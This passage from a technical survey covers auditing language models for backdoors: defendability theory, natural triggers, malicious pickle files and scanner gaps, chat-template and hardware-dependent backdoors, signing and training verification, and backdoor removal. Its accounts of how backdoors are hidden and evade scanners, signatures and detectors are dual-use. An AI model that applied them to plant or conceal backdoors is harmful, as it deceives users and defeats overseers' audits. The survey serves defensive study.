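where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. Defence is therefore reliable only if the backdoor affects a much smaller share of inputs than one divided by the VC dimension.

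To win, the defender labels a small sample of random inputs with the function it received, learns a new function from this sample, and uses the new function to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The sample will probably contain no input on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree, so the prediction should match $f$. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if most predictions differ from the received function's answer.

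This strategy can take exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn the class, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. Some classes are easier to defend than to learn. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender only has to check whether the input led to an unusually long series of questions.

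If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, efficient defence is impossible for the class of all programs of moderate size. The attacker can scramble the program so that even an auditor who has both the program and the trigger can't tell that anything is wrong. Christiano and colleagues think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, though a trained network could be hard to understand in a looser sense. They also note that the defender in their example could easily detect the trigger if given a secret used to build the program, so information about how a model was made might make defence feasible.

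### Backdoors that nobody planted

The definitions so far compare a backdoored model with a clean one, but clean models can have triggers too. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found natural counterparts to most of the known attacks it examined. In one normally trained image classifier, natural triggers made the model label every tested picture of a cat as a bird. The study also reports such triggers in language models.

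Reese and colleagues' example of cows and grassy backgrounds suggests that this happens when a model learns a shortcut that works on its training data. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) found the same pattern in models that analyse programs. Some tokens happened to occur much more often with one label in clean training data, and adding them to a program could activate the model's natural backdoor. The study suggests correcting the bias in the data, since there are no poisoned examples to remove.

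An auditor who defines a backdoor by its effect has to decide how strong the effect must be. Choudhary and colleagues also tested their triggers on the clean models. The success rate was below 3% in six of the nine combinations of network and dataset, but averaged 28.6% in one. They treat the success rate on clean models as a classifier's natural error rate, although an attacker who can try many pictures might find it useful.

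Defining a backdoor by who planted it has a different problem, because it may be impossible to determine from the weights whether anyone planted one. In the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, honest training and the attacker's procedure could produce the same matrix, and the model would have a backdoor only if somebody had kept the key. Christiano and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in their game. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, the "original" function could be the one that behaves strangely on the trigger, and the "backdoored" function could be the result of removing that behavior. They rule this out by drawing the trigger at random after the attacker has chosen the original.

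Saying that a set of weights "contains no backdoor" therefore has no precise meaning. An auditor can test something more specific, such as whether any phrase of up to three tokens makes the model give a particular answer on more than half of a fixed set of prompts. A model with such a backdoor would fail the test whether the backdoor was planted or arose naturally.

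## Checking a model's files, origin and training record

Someone other than the developer may have copied, converted or altered a downloaded model's files. An auditor can check whether the files are safe to open, whether they are the ones the developer released, and whether the documented training could have produced them. These checks don't require recognising a backdoor, so they can expose some tampering that is provably undetectable from the weights.

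### Files that run code when they load

Microsoft distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights, and recommends malware scanners as the first line of defence only against code tampering. Malicious code often gets in through pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loading program follows to rebuild the saved object. Some instructions import a function and call it with arguments stored in the file. In ordinary model files, these instructions rebuild the model's layers, but an attacker can use them to start a program, send data elsewhere or change files. The code runs as soon as someone loads the model, before they send it a prompt.

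Safer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF restrict a file to fixed kinds of data, so the loader has no such instructions to follow. But pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026. It found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%), including files published by OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

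*ShadowPickle* (2026) cites press reports of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in 2024, and of others in February 2025 that used broken pickle files to evade detection. Qin and colleagues' results suggest that malicious files are rare among popular models. The team inspected 21 pickle files that Hugging Face's scanner had labelled "unsafe" and 685 files for which the site had no valid scan result, and found that all of them were harmless.

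### What malware scanners find and miss

Most scanners read the instructions without running them and flag a file based on the names of the functions it imports. Some scanners use a list of forbidden functions, and others use a list of permitted ones. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on these 706 harmless files, seven published examples that hide pickle data from scanners, and two attacks of their own.

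| Scanner | Lists used | Files it could scan | Harmless files wrongly flagged | The two new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 69.8% | 4.2% | Missed both |
| PickleScan | Both kinds | 97.5% | 25.4% | Flagged both |
| Fickling | Permitted functions | 98.3% | 99.6% | Could not scan them |

(False alarms are a share of the harmless files that each tool managed to scan.)

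None of the three scanners could scan the seven hidden examples, because they look for pickle data in different places from the software that loads the model. A scanner may therefore report no problem without having read the dangerous part. Lists of forbidden functions also leave gaps, since Python offers many ways to do the same thing. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) tested 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and even the best scanner missed 89% of them.

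The false alarms have a similar cause. Many harmless image-recognition models call a general-purpose Python function that attacks also use, so its name alone doesn't show what the file will do. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, looks at how the file uses each function:

1. It lets the normal loading software locate the pickle data, then intercepts the data before any instruction runs.
2. It simulates the instructions. When one would import or call a function that isn't on a list of safe ones, DITTO only records what would have happened.
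3. It discards the routine steps. In one malicious file, this left 2 of 258 recorded states.
4. A language model reads the rest and judges whether the file is only rebuilding a model.

In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught all the malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. If one pickle file in a thousand is malicious, about one in eight files that DITTO flags would be malicious, compared with at best one in 255 for PickleScan. Because the test included only 92 malicious files, DITTO's true miss rate could be as high as 3.2% at 95% confidence. The team that built DITTO also created the benchmark, which includes the two attacks the team had discovered.

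An alternative is a restricted loader, which refuses to call any function that isn't on an approved list. This prevents many attacks but also blocks some legitimate models. *PickleBall* (2025) describes such a loader, which failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in the paper's evaluation. An auditor who can get the same weights in Safetensors format avoids the problem.

A safe file format doesn't make the weights safe. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run malicious code. In such an attack, the file contains no code, but the model writes a harmful command and the agent runs it.

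### Chat templates and configuration files

A chat model also comes with a chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the text format the model was trained on. It runs every time someone sends a message and adds the markers that show who is speaking. GGUF files store the template alongside the weights.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) showed that an altered chat template can act as a backdoor. When the user's message contains a trigger phrase, the template adds a hidden instruction to the prompt, and the model follows it. Otherwise the template works normally. Across 18 models, the trigger reduced factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, while performance on ordinary prompts did not measurably change. The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated scans.

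The weights in such a file are identical to the original's, so comparing them would reveal nothing. Running the template in a sandbox, isolated so that it can't harm the computer, doesn't help either, because templates are supposed to add text to prompts.

This kind of backdoor is much easier to find than one in the weights if somebody reads the template. The backdoor takes fewer than ten lines, but a template can be hundreds of lines long and contain many legitimate conditions. The quickest check is to compare the template with the one the original developer published and explain every difference. A repository could check templates on a large scale. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates in them. At ten minutes each, one person could read all the templates in about 13 weeks.

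Other configuration files need the same comparison because they can change the tokenizer, the default instructions or the code that runs the model, which all affect what the user gets.

### Hashes and signatures

An auditor can check whether files match the developer's originals by comparing their hashes, which are short fingerprints also used to find duplicate documents and known illegal images. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a fixed number of bits, such as 256, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

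A hash published next to a download is little use if an attacker can replace both. A digital signature solves this by linking the hash to a key that only the publisher has:

1. The publisher computes the hash of every file in the release and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The publisher hashes this list to get a short digest $d$, and computes a signature $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, d)$ with a private key.
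3. The user downloads the files and the signature, and recomputes the digest $d'$ from the files.
4. The user runs $\mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, d', \sigma)$ with the publisher's public key. The check succeeds only if $d' = d$ and the matching private key made the signature.

The user also has to know that the public key belongs to the publisher. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, handles this without permanent keys. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains, publishers log in with an existing account and receive a short-lived certificate. A public log then records the signature, so others can see who signed what.

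The OpenSSF Model Signing specification applies these steps to a model's whole directory of files. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way. But a signature protects only users who check it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking it when a server downloads a model is still a manual step. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, reports a similar gap in four leading coding agents, which were supposed to install only a reviewed version of each plugin, identified by its hash, but never verified that the code they received matched it. An attacker could use this to run code on the developer's computer.

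A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed exactly these files. Checking the signature would expose somebody who downloads a published checkpoint, edits a few neurons as in the Lazarus attack, and passes it off as the original. But a model with a valid signature can still be unsafe, because the publisher may have trained it on poisoned data, or an attacker may have signed a malicious model under their own name.

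Signatures can miss even tampering that happens after release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers often sign only the weights or the packaged program, leaving out templates and configuration files. An attacker can then change the model's behaviour by editing these files without invalidating the signature. Signing the entire release and checking the signature whenever the model runs would close this gap.

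Quantising a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits to save memory, changes the file and therefore its hash, so the original signature no longer applies. Fogel and colleagues explain that developers usually release full-precision weights and volunteers make the quantised files that most people use. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every such step requires new hashes and a new signature, which takes time for models larger than a terabyte. If the conversion program always gives the same output for the same input, an auditor can convert the signed original again and compare the hashes instead of trusting the volunteer.

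### Bills of materials and provenance records

A bill of materials lists what went into a piece of software. CycloneDX, one of the main standards, has a version for machine learning that covers models and datasets. The most useful entries for an auditor are the exact base model, the datasets with their hashes and download dates, and any model that generated training text. Without them, the auditor may subtract the wrong base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model, or be unable to trace illegal material to its source.

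A provenance record describes how files were made. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that records under SLSA, a software standard, list the system that built the software, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of all its inputs. SLSA's higher levels also require builds to run in isolation and two people to review changes.

Both kinds of record depend on the honesty and knowledge of whoever writes them. A signature shows who made the statement, and a reader cannot tell from the record if a dataset was left out. An auditor has to check the training itself to find out whether the developer trained on the listed data and nothing else.

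### Committing to the data and replaying the training

The simplest check is to repeat the entire training run, but this takes as much computation as the original. Berghoff proposed checking random parts of the run instead. Before anyone knows which parts will be checked, the developer has to commit to a complete record of the run in a way that makes any later change visible.

A hash tree makes this practical. The developer hashes every training example, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until a single root hash is left. The developer signs the root. To prove later that example $a_0$ belongs to the dataset, the developer reveals it together with the neighbouring hash $b_j$ at each level, and the auditor computes

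$$a_1 = H(a_0 \,|\, b_0),\quad a_2 = H(a_1 \,|\, b_1),\quad \dots$$

until reaching the root, where the vertical bar means joining two strings. For a billion documents this takes only 30 neighbouring hashes, about a kilobyte, and the other documents stay private. The same tree also covers the training settings, the order of the examples, the random seed and a series of checkpoints.

The auditor then picks segments of the run at random, trains the checkpoint at the start of each segment on the recorded examples, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

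Jia and colleagues introduced this kind of record in 2021 as proof-of-learning. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes the proof as consisting of checkpoints, the indices of the examples used between them, and extra information such as the state of the optimiser, the program that updates the weights. It was meant to establish that somebody owned a model by showing that they had trained it. Other researchers soon found ways to fake such records. An attacker could, for example, start from "random" weights that were already close to the finished model, or choose examples that push the weights in a desired direction.

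Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter goal, which they call proof of training data. The method should catch a developer who lies about the dataset even if the lie costs more computing than honest training. To stop the developer from choosing convenient starting weights or a convenient order, they derive the random seed from the data:

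$$s = H\bigl(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\dots\circ H(d_a)\circ s_{\text{rand}}\bigr),$$

where $d_1,\dots,d_a$ are the training examples, $\circ$ joins strings, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a 32-bit number that lets the developer try different seeds. A public random number generator turns $s$ into the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one letter in one document then changes both completely, so a developer can't swap in a different dataset afterwards and keep the same checkpoints.

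Retraining a segment never gives exactly the same weights, for reasons explained below, so the auditor needs a tolerance. If $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the recorded checkpoints and $\hat W_i$ is the auditor's result, the error is

$$e_i = \frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i\rVert}{\tfrac12\bigl(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert\bigr)}.$$

Suppose the weights move a distance of 10 during the segment in both versions and end up 0.5 apart. The error is then 0.5/10 = 0.05. The auditor measures how much honest repetitions differ and rejects segments with a larger error.

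Retraining takes a lot of computing, so Choi and colleagues added a less demanding test for every segment. A model predicts text it has just been trained on slightly better than comparable text it has never seen. They measure this as the average loss on unseen examples minus the loss on a training example. The difference is usually largest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on that example, then fades. If a developer fakes a checkpoint by averaging two others, this peak is missing. Testing 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% of the computing used for the original training.

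The researchers tested the method mainly on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and found the same memorisation pattern in public checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters. The method exposed records that joined two training runs and records that listed data not used to train the model. Secretly added data was harder to detect because the memorisation test can't find examples that the auditor doesn't have, but retraining did reveal a segment in which 5% of the data came from an undisclosed source.

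### How much has to be checked

Sampling works against large deceptions but not against small ones. If a run has $m$ segments, the developer has falsified $a$ of them and the auditor checks $v$ at random, the chance of missing all the false ones is

$$p = \prod_{i=0}^{v-1}\Bigl(1-\frac{a}{m-i}\Bigr) \approx e^{-av/m}.$$

In an example by Berghoff, an auditor who checks 50 of 2,500 segments has about a 90% chance of missing all five false ones. If only one segment is false, the chance $p$ of missing it is exactly $1 - v/m$, where $v$ is the number of segments checked and $m$ is the total. The auditor then has to check 95% of the segments to have a 95% chance of finding it. The developer may also understate the number of training steps in a segment and use the unreported steps to train on a large amount of poisoned data.

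Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect small additions of data or small changes to the weights, and that an attacker could use either to insert a backdoor. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to rule out backdoors, since a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to install one.

### Making training repeatable to the last bit

The tolerance exists because computers round numbers. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged, so $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0 while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chip models add them in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example of the same calculation producing 0 on one NVIDIA chip and 0.0020 on another. Such differences grow over thousands of training steps.

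Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, made an entire training run at the company Gensyn exactly reproducible. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order on every type of chip, rounds in the same way everywhere, and computes each random number directly from the seed and its position. It also keeps the training text in the same order however many machines share the work. A difference of even one bit between the record and a replay therefore shows that something is wrong.

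They used this to train a 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, which took about 28 days on 48 H100 processors. They published the data, the code, a hash for each of the 80,957 training steps and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay steps on a single ordinary computer. Training was about five times slower than with standard software on the same machines.

At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step, about a day for the 100 steps between two checkpoints, and almost two and a half years for the whole run, so they want many volunteers to check different steps. Complete coverage matters because all 250 of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents would fill less than a tenth of one step. A backdoor introduced in a single step might fade during the rest of the training, but it isn't safe to rely on that.

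### Zero-knowledge proofs

Replaying training requires the data and weights, which most developers won't hand over. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can instead prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it.

The developer first commits to the weights and data with short fingerprints, then writes the calculation as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a long sum. A technique called sumcheck takes $n$ rounds to prove that a sum of $2^n$ terms has the stated value. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the developer must answer with a simple polynomial that fits the earlier answers. A developer who started with a false total would almost certainly fail. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the developer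 proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

Checking such a proof takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the resources that current systems need.

| What the proof shows | System | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A committed model processed a given text | zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens |
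| A committed model produced a given answer | Attestable | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second |
| One step of LoRA fine-tuning was correct | VeriLoRA | 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes |
| Each step of privacy-protecting training limited and blurred the influence of single examples | VeriDP | 11 million | 0.3 to 8.5 seconds per example |
| A committed checkpoint reaches a certain score | zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | About 2 minutes for 512 tokens, main operations only |

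The systems use different hardware, security levels and number formats, so the times aren't directly comparable. These differences may explain part of the large gap between zkLLM and Attestable.

Proving a small fine-tune is already feasible. Proving a thousand steps with VeriLoRA would take at most about three days on one processor. But each step takes about 1,000 times as long to prove as to carry out. At that ratio, proving OPEN-1B's 28 days of training on the same machines would take 76 years. Memory is another limit, because the proof covers every intermediate number. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fits on one processor only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

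*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation needed to prove how a model was trained by proving only its test score. The auditor and developer first agree on a measure, such as the loss on a text, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves the score. This lets a regulator confirm test results without seeing the weights, but a backdoored model that behaves normally without its trigger would pass. The proof applies to a rounded copy of the weights, so somebody still has to show that the model in use matches that copy.

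Zero-knowledge proofs could also let auditors search training data that the developer keeps secret. In ZkAudit, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) summarises, the developer commits to the dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of a function they choose, such as a count of the documents that contain a phrase from a newly discovered attack.

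### Attested hardware

Some processors can produce signed evidence of which program they ran. The manufacturer builds a private key into the chip, and the chip isolates the program and its data from the rest of the machine. When the program starts, the chip computes the program's hash and uses the key to sign a report containing that hash. Anyone who knows the hash of the approved training program can check the report and conclude that this program ran, without seeing the data.

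This is fast because the chip computes as usual and only has to sign a report. But Xia and colleagues point out that the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the way the isolation was built. An attacker who extracts the key or finds a flaw in the isolation could produce false reports.

Another option is to have several providers do the same calculation and compare the results. If they disagree, a referee finds the first step at which they differ and repeats only that one. This works if at least one provider is honest and the results are repeatable to the last bit.

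### What a correct record leaves open

Even perfect verification shows only that certain data and code produced certain weights. Berghoff stressed that somebody still has to check the data, because correct training on poisoned data produces a poisoned model. For example, anyone can replay every step of OPEN-1B's training run, but that doesn't reveal whether its 400 billion tokens contain 250 poisoned documents. About 80% of the text comes from the web, and the developers relied mainly on the quality filters of the public datasets they used, which aren't designed to find poison. The training record does help if someone discovers an attack later, because they can search the exact text the model was trained on.

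A supplier can also hide a backdoor in the random numbers used in training, as in the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues. The training record will then pass every replay. They suggest three remedies: the customer supplies the random numbers, the supplier proves that it drew them correctly, or several servers generate them together, in which case only one server needs to be honest.

Deriving the seed from the dataset, as Choi and colleagues do, partly provides the second remedy. A developer can still try many seeds and keep the best one, but is very unlikely to find one whose random numbers contain a chosen secret pattern. OPEN-1B uses the single seed 42 for everything, which leaves even less room for manipulation. Verifying the code and random numbers would also make Kaneko's result on poisoned labels more useful to auditors, because it would rule out most other ways of installing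 a secret trigger rule.

None of the remedies helps much if the customer is also buying expertise. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that verification works when both sides have agreed on a standard procedure and the supplier merely runs it. If the supplier chooses the network's design and training method, the auditor has to judge whether those choices are honest, and replaying the training can't show whether they are.

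### Is the service running the model it claims to run?

People who use a model through an online service never see its files. The provider could save money by running a smaller or more heavily quantised model than the one it advertises, and an audit of the advertised model would then be little help in judging the answers users get.

The easiest tests use only the model's answers. An auditor can ask the model what it is, compare its benchmark scores with published ones, or train a classifier to recognise its style. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that a dishonest provider can defeat these tests by recognising the known questions and sending only those to the real model.

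Statistical tests avoid fixed questions. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model, collects answers from both sources and measures how far apart they are, for instance by the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)],$$

where $k$ measures the similarity of two answers, $y$ and $y'$ come from the trusted copy $P$, and $z$ and $z'$ from the other model $Q$. The value is zero if the two produce the same distribution of answers. But a provider can send only a random share $q$ of the requests to the cheaper model, which reduces the squared distance to $q^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)$. If one request in ten goes to the cheaper model, the signal shrinks to 1% of its size, and the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect it.

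A provider that cooperates can offer stronger evidence. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service whose output depends only on the model, the type of chip, the prompt, the random seed and the decoding settings. Anyone with the model and the same type of chip can repeat a request and detect a substitution if even one bit of the output differs. This doesn't work for secret models unless a trusted party holds a copy. For services that reveal very little, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes that a trusted auditor hold secret verification material and check it against the summaries of the model's reasoning that users can already see.

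*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that attested hardware is currently the most robust option. The chip's report must cover the weights and the software that runs them, and users need published hashes to compare it with. If the report also covers the chat template, users can confirm that the service is running the same files an auditor examined.

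## Repeating audits after deployment and acting on the results

An audit result applies to the files, settings and machines the auditor examined. After release, the owner may fine-tune the model, compress it or move it to new servers, and researchers may publish an attack the auditor didn't look for. Most of these changes make only part of the audit out of date, so the owner rarely has to repeat all of it.

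### Which changes call for a new audit

| Event | What it can introduce | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New fine-tuning data | Poisoned examples | Search of the new data, weight comparison, trigger search |
| New adapter | A backdoor in the added matrices | Weight checks on the adapter, trigger search with the adapter attached |
| Compression to lower precision | Small changes to nearly every weight | Behaviour tests and trigger search on the compressed model |
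| New hardware, compiler or serving software | Different rounding, or a changed chat template | File comparison, then behaviour tests and trigger search on the new system |
| Newly published attack | Nothing, but the old audit may not cover it | Search of the stored data and weights for signs of that attack |

The second audit of a model can be easier than the first because auditors can subtract the weights of the last audited checkpoint from the current weights and examine the difference. But if the first audit missed a backdoor, both sets of weights will contain it, so it won't appear in the difference.

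Auditors may also need to reset detection thresholds. Reese and colleagues found that many TrojAI detectors worked well with a new architecture or source dataset but were extremely sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. If the owner changes the training recipe, the auditor should reset the threshold using clean models trained the new way.

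Compression doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of three backdoored Llama models to 4 bits, and all three backdoors still worked on most triggered prompts.

### When the running model differs from the audited one

A model can behave differently on two machines even when they load identical weights. *Weight2Shell* (2026), a demonstration that the security company CertiK described in November, used a coding agent with permission to run commands. When the team typed a short greeting, the agent opened the calculator if the model ran on a Mac, but only replied politely if it ran on an NVIDIA A100 processor. The weight files on the two machines had the same hash, and the model's code did not check which device it was on.

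The model behaved differently on the two machines because the Mac's software rounded certain extremely small numbers to zero, while the A100's software kept them. CertiK had trained the model so that this difference determined whether it output a request to run a command. An auditor who tested the model only on the A100 would have seen nothing wrong, and comparing hashes wouldn't have revealed the problem either.

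In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Sander and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that the platform triggers, regardless of the prompt. A backdoor can also depend on compilers, which rewrite a model's calculations so that they run faster. Researchers have built models whose trigger does nothing until somebody compiles the model, and existing detectors did not flag the uncompiled versions.

These are all laboratory constructions, so they show that such backdoors are possible but not that anyone is distributing them. Harmless rounding differences, on the other hand, are common. To tell the two apart, an auditor can give both systems the same prompts and answers and compare the probabilities they assign to each token $y_t$:

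$$D = \max_t \bigl|\log p_{\text{audited}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{running}}(y_t)\bigr|.$$

Measuring $D$ for a trusted model on the same two systems shows how large it normally is. A much larger value for the suspect model would be a reason to investigate. This should work well for a backdoor that needs no special prompt, but ordinary prompts won't reveal one that needs both a particular platform and a particular phrase. The auditor should therefore also run the trigger search on the hardware and software that users will get.

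### From cheap checks to expensive ones

| Step | Access needed | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare hashes, signatures, templates and settings with the audited release | Files | Whether earlier results still apply and the files are safe to load |
| 2. Search any new training data | Data | Whether to train on it |
| 3. Compute weight statistics and the difference from the last audited checkpoint | Weights and a trusted reference | Which models to examine first |
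| 4. Run ordinary prompts on the audited and the new system | Queries, preferably with token probabilities | Whether the new system behaves like the audited one |
| 5. Search for a trigger on the new system | Weights, or token probabilities for some methods | Whether to hold the model back |
| 6. Investigate with people and AI agents | Everything available | Whether to release, repair or discard the model |

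The first step takes minutes, and the last can take days. A model that fails an early check may not need the later ones. For example, if a file doesn't match its signature, the owner can refuse to load it. Passing an early check is much weaker evidence than failing one, because a poisoned model can have a valid signature and ordinary weight statistics. A model that will control something important should go through every step that the auditor's access allows.

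Reese and colleagues also found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team, probably because different methods make different mistakes. But the gains from combining detectors did not always carry over to the holdout models.

### Ten backdoored models among 10,000

Microsoft's scanner had a detection rate of 87.8% in its main test, and its false positive rate could be as high as 20.6%. Suppose a company runs this scanner on 10,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors, and a reviewer needs half an hour to check each flagged model.

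| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 20.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models found | About 9 | About 9 |
| Clean models flagged | About 100 | About 2,060 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8% | 0.4% |
| Time to check all flags | 54 hours | 1,030 hours |
| Chance that an unflagged model has a backdoor | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 6,500 |

The scan finds the same number of backdoored models in both cases, but the higher rate creates 19 times as much work. At that rate, one person would need about half a year to check every flag. The company could pay for this or add a second test that clears most of the clean models first. Testing a few hundred more clean models before the scan would show which column is more accurate.

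The scan lowers the chance that any one unflagged model has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to less than 1 in 6,000. If the scanner detects each backdoor independently, the chance that it finds all ten is only $0.878^{10}$, or about 27%, so the collection as a whole may still contain a backdoor. The detection rate could also be much lower for backdoors unlike the one in the test.

Frequent scanning creates more false alarms. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent results, 12 monthly scans would have an 11% chance of flagging a clean model at least once. With a false positive rate of 20.6%, the chance would be 94%. In practice, repeated scans of an unchanged model probably make many of the same mistakes, so they add less information than a different method would. Repeating an audit after a change or a new discovery therefore makes more sense than simply repeating it on a fixed schedule.

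### What to do after a finding

The auditor should first confirm the finding by running the suspected trigger in isolation, and keep copies of the files, hashes and logs. The owner then has four main options.

Discarding the model is the safest choice if a clean replacement exists. If someone altered the files after release, the owner can go back to the signed original.

If the problem came from fine-tuning data, the owner can remove the poisoned examples and retrain the model from an earlier checkpoint. This doesn't help if the base model already had the backdoor.

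A filter can block a backdoor's trigger by rejecting prompts that contain it or deleting it from them. This is quick and leaves the weights unchanged, but other text may also activate the backdoor. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, searched for substitute triggers in models with backdoors that make them answer harmful requests. In Llama-2-7B, the original triggers worked 82% of the time on average, and the substitutes, mostly meaningless strings of characters, worked 80% of the time. A filter that blocks only the original trigger would miss all of these substitutes, though some of them might also get around the safety training of a clean model.

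A filter can check a model's activations instead of words. Reese and colleagues describe one for street-sign classifiers that compares each picture's activations with those of 300 reference pictures. Attacks still succeeded 20% of the time when the filter rejected suspicious pictures, and 7% when it corrected their activations. With plain pruning of the weights, attacks succeeded 24% of the time, and the accuracy of clean models fell to 51%. Training the filter required 288 classifiers, half of them backdoored, and few model owners have such a set.

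*Edit the weights.* The owner can retrain or weaken the parts of the model that seem to carry the backdoor. To judge such a repair, TrojAI combined the reduction in the attack success rate (ASR) with the change in ordinary performance $U$:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{U_{\text{after}}}{U_{\text{before}}}.$$

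BEEAR, one of the repair methods that Iwahana and colleagues tested, cut a backdoor's success rate from 84% to 8%, a reduction of about 90%. But the model kept only 30% of its score for helpful answers, which fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. BEEAR's fidelity, the product of these two fractions, is therefore only $0.90 \times 0.30 = 0.27$.

### Attempts to remove unknown backdoors

Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance is still unsolved. The methods in TrojAI reduced the threat, but a defender couldn't be certain that none of the backdoor was left. Three studies from 2026 made progress on backdoors whose triggers the defender doesn't know.

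Iwahana and colleagues use a similar approach to the one Huang and colleagues tested, in which the defender adds a second backdoor and then removes it. They first train the model on 200 examples that pair a known "dummy" trigger with the suspected payload. They then train it on 200 examples that pair the same trigger with proper answers. To see why this might affect the unknown backdoor, they measured the average change that a trigger $t$ causes in the activations at layer $\ell$:

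$$\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[h_\ell(x_i \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x_i)\bigr].$$

For backdoors with the same payload, these changes pointed in similar directions in the middle and later layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds. Training away the response to one trigger may therefore weaken the response to others with the same payload.

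The table shows how often three unknown triggers made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests after different treatments.

| Treatment | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Removing half of the adapter's weights | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| Compression to 4 bits | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| Adding and removing a dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

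The dummy method also cut the success rate to 3% or less in Qwen and Mistral models, though the Mistral models' answers became somewhat less helpful. The method's main weakness is that the defender has to guess the payload. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues did not test an attacker who designs a backdoor to resist this treatment.

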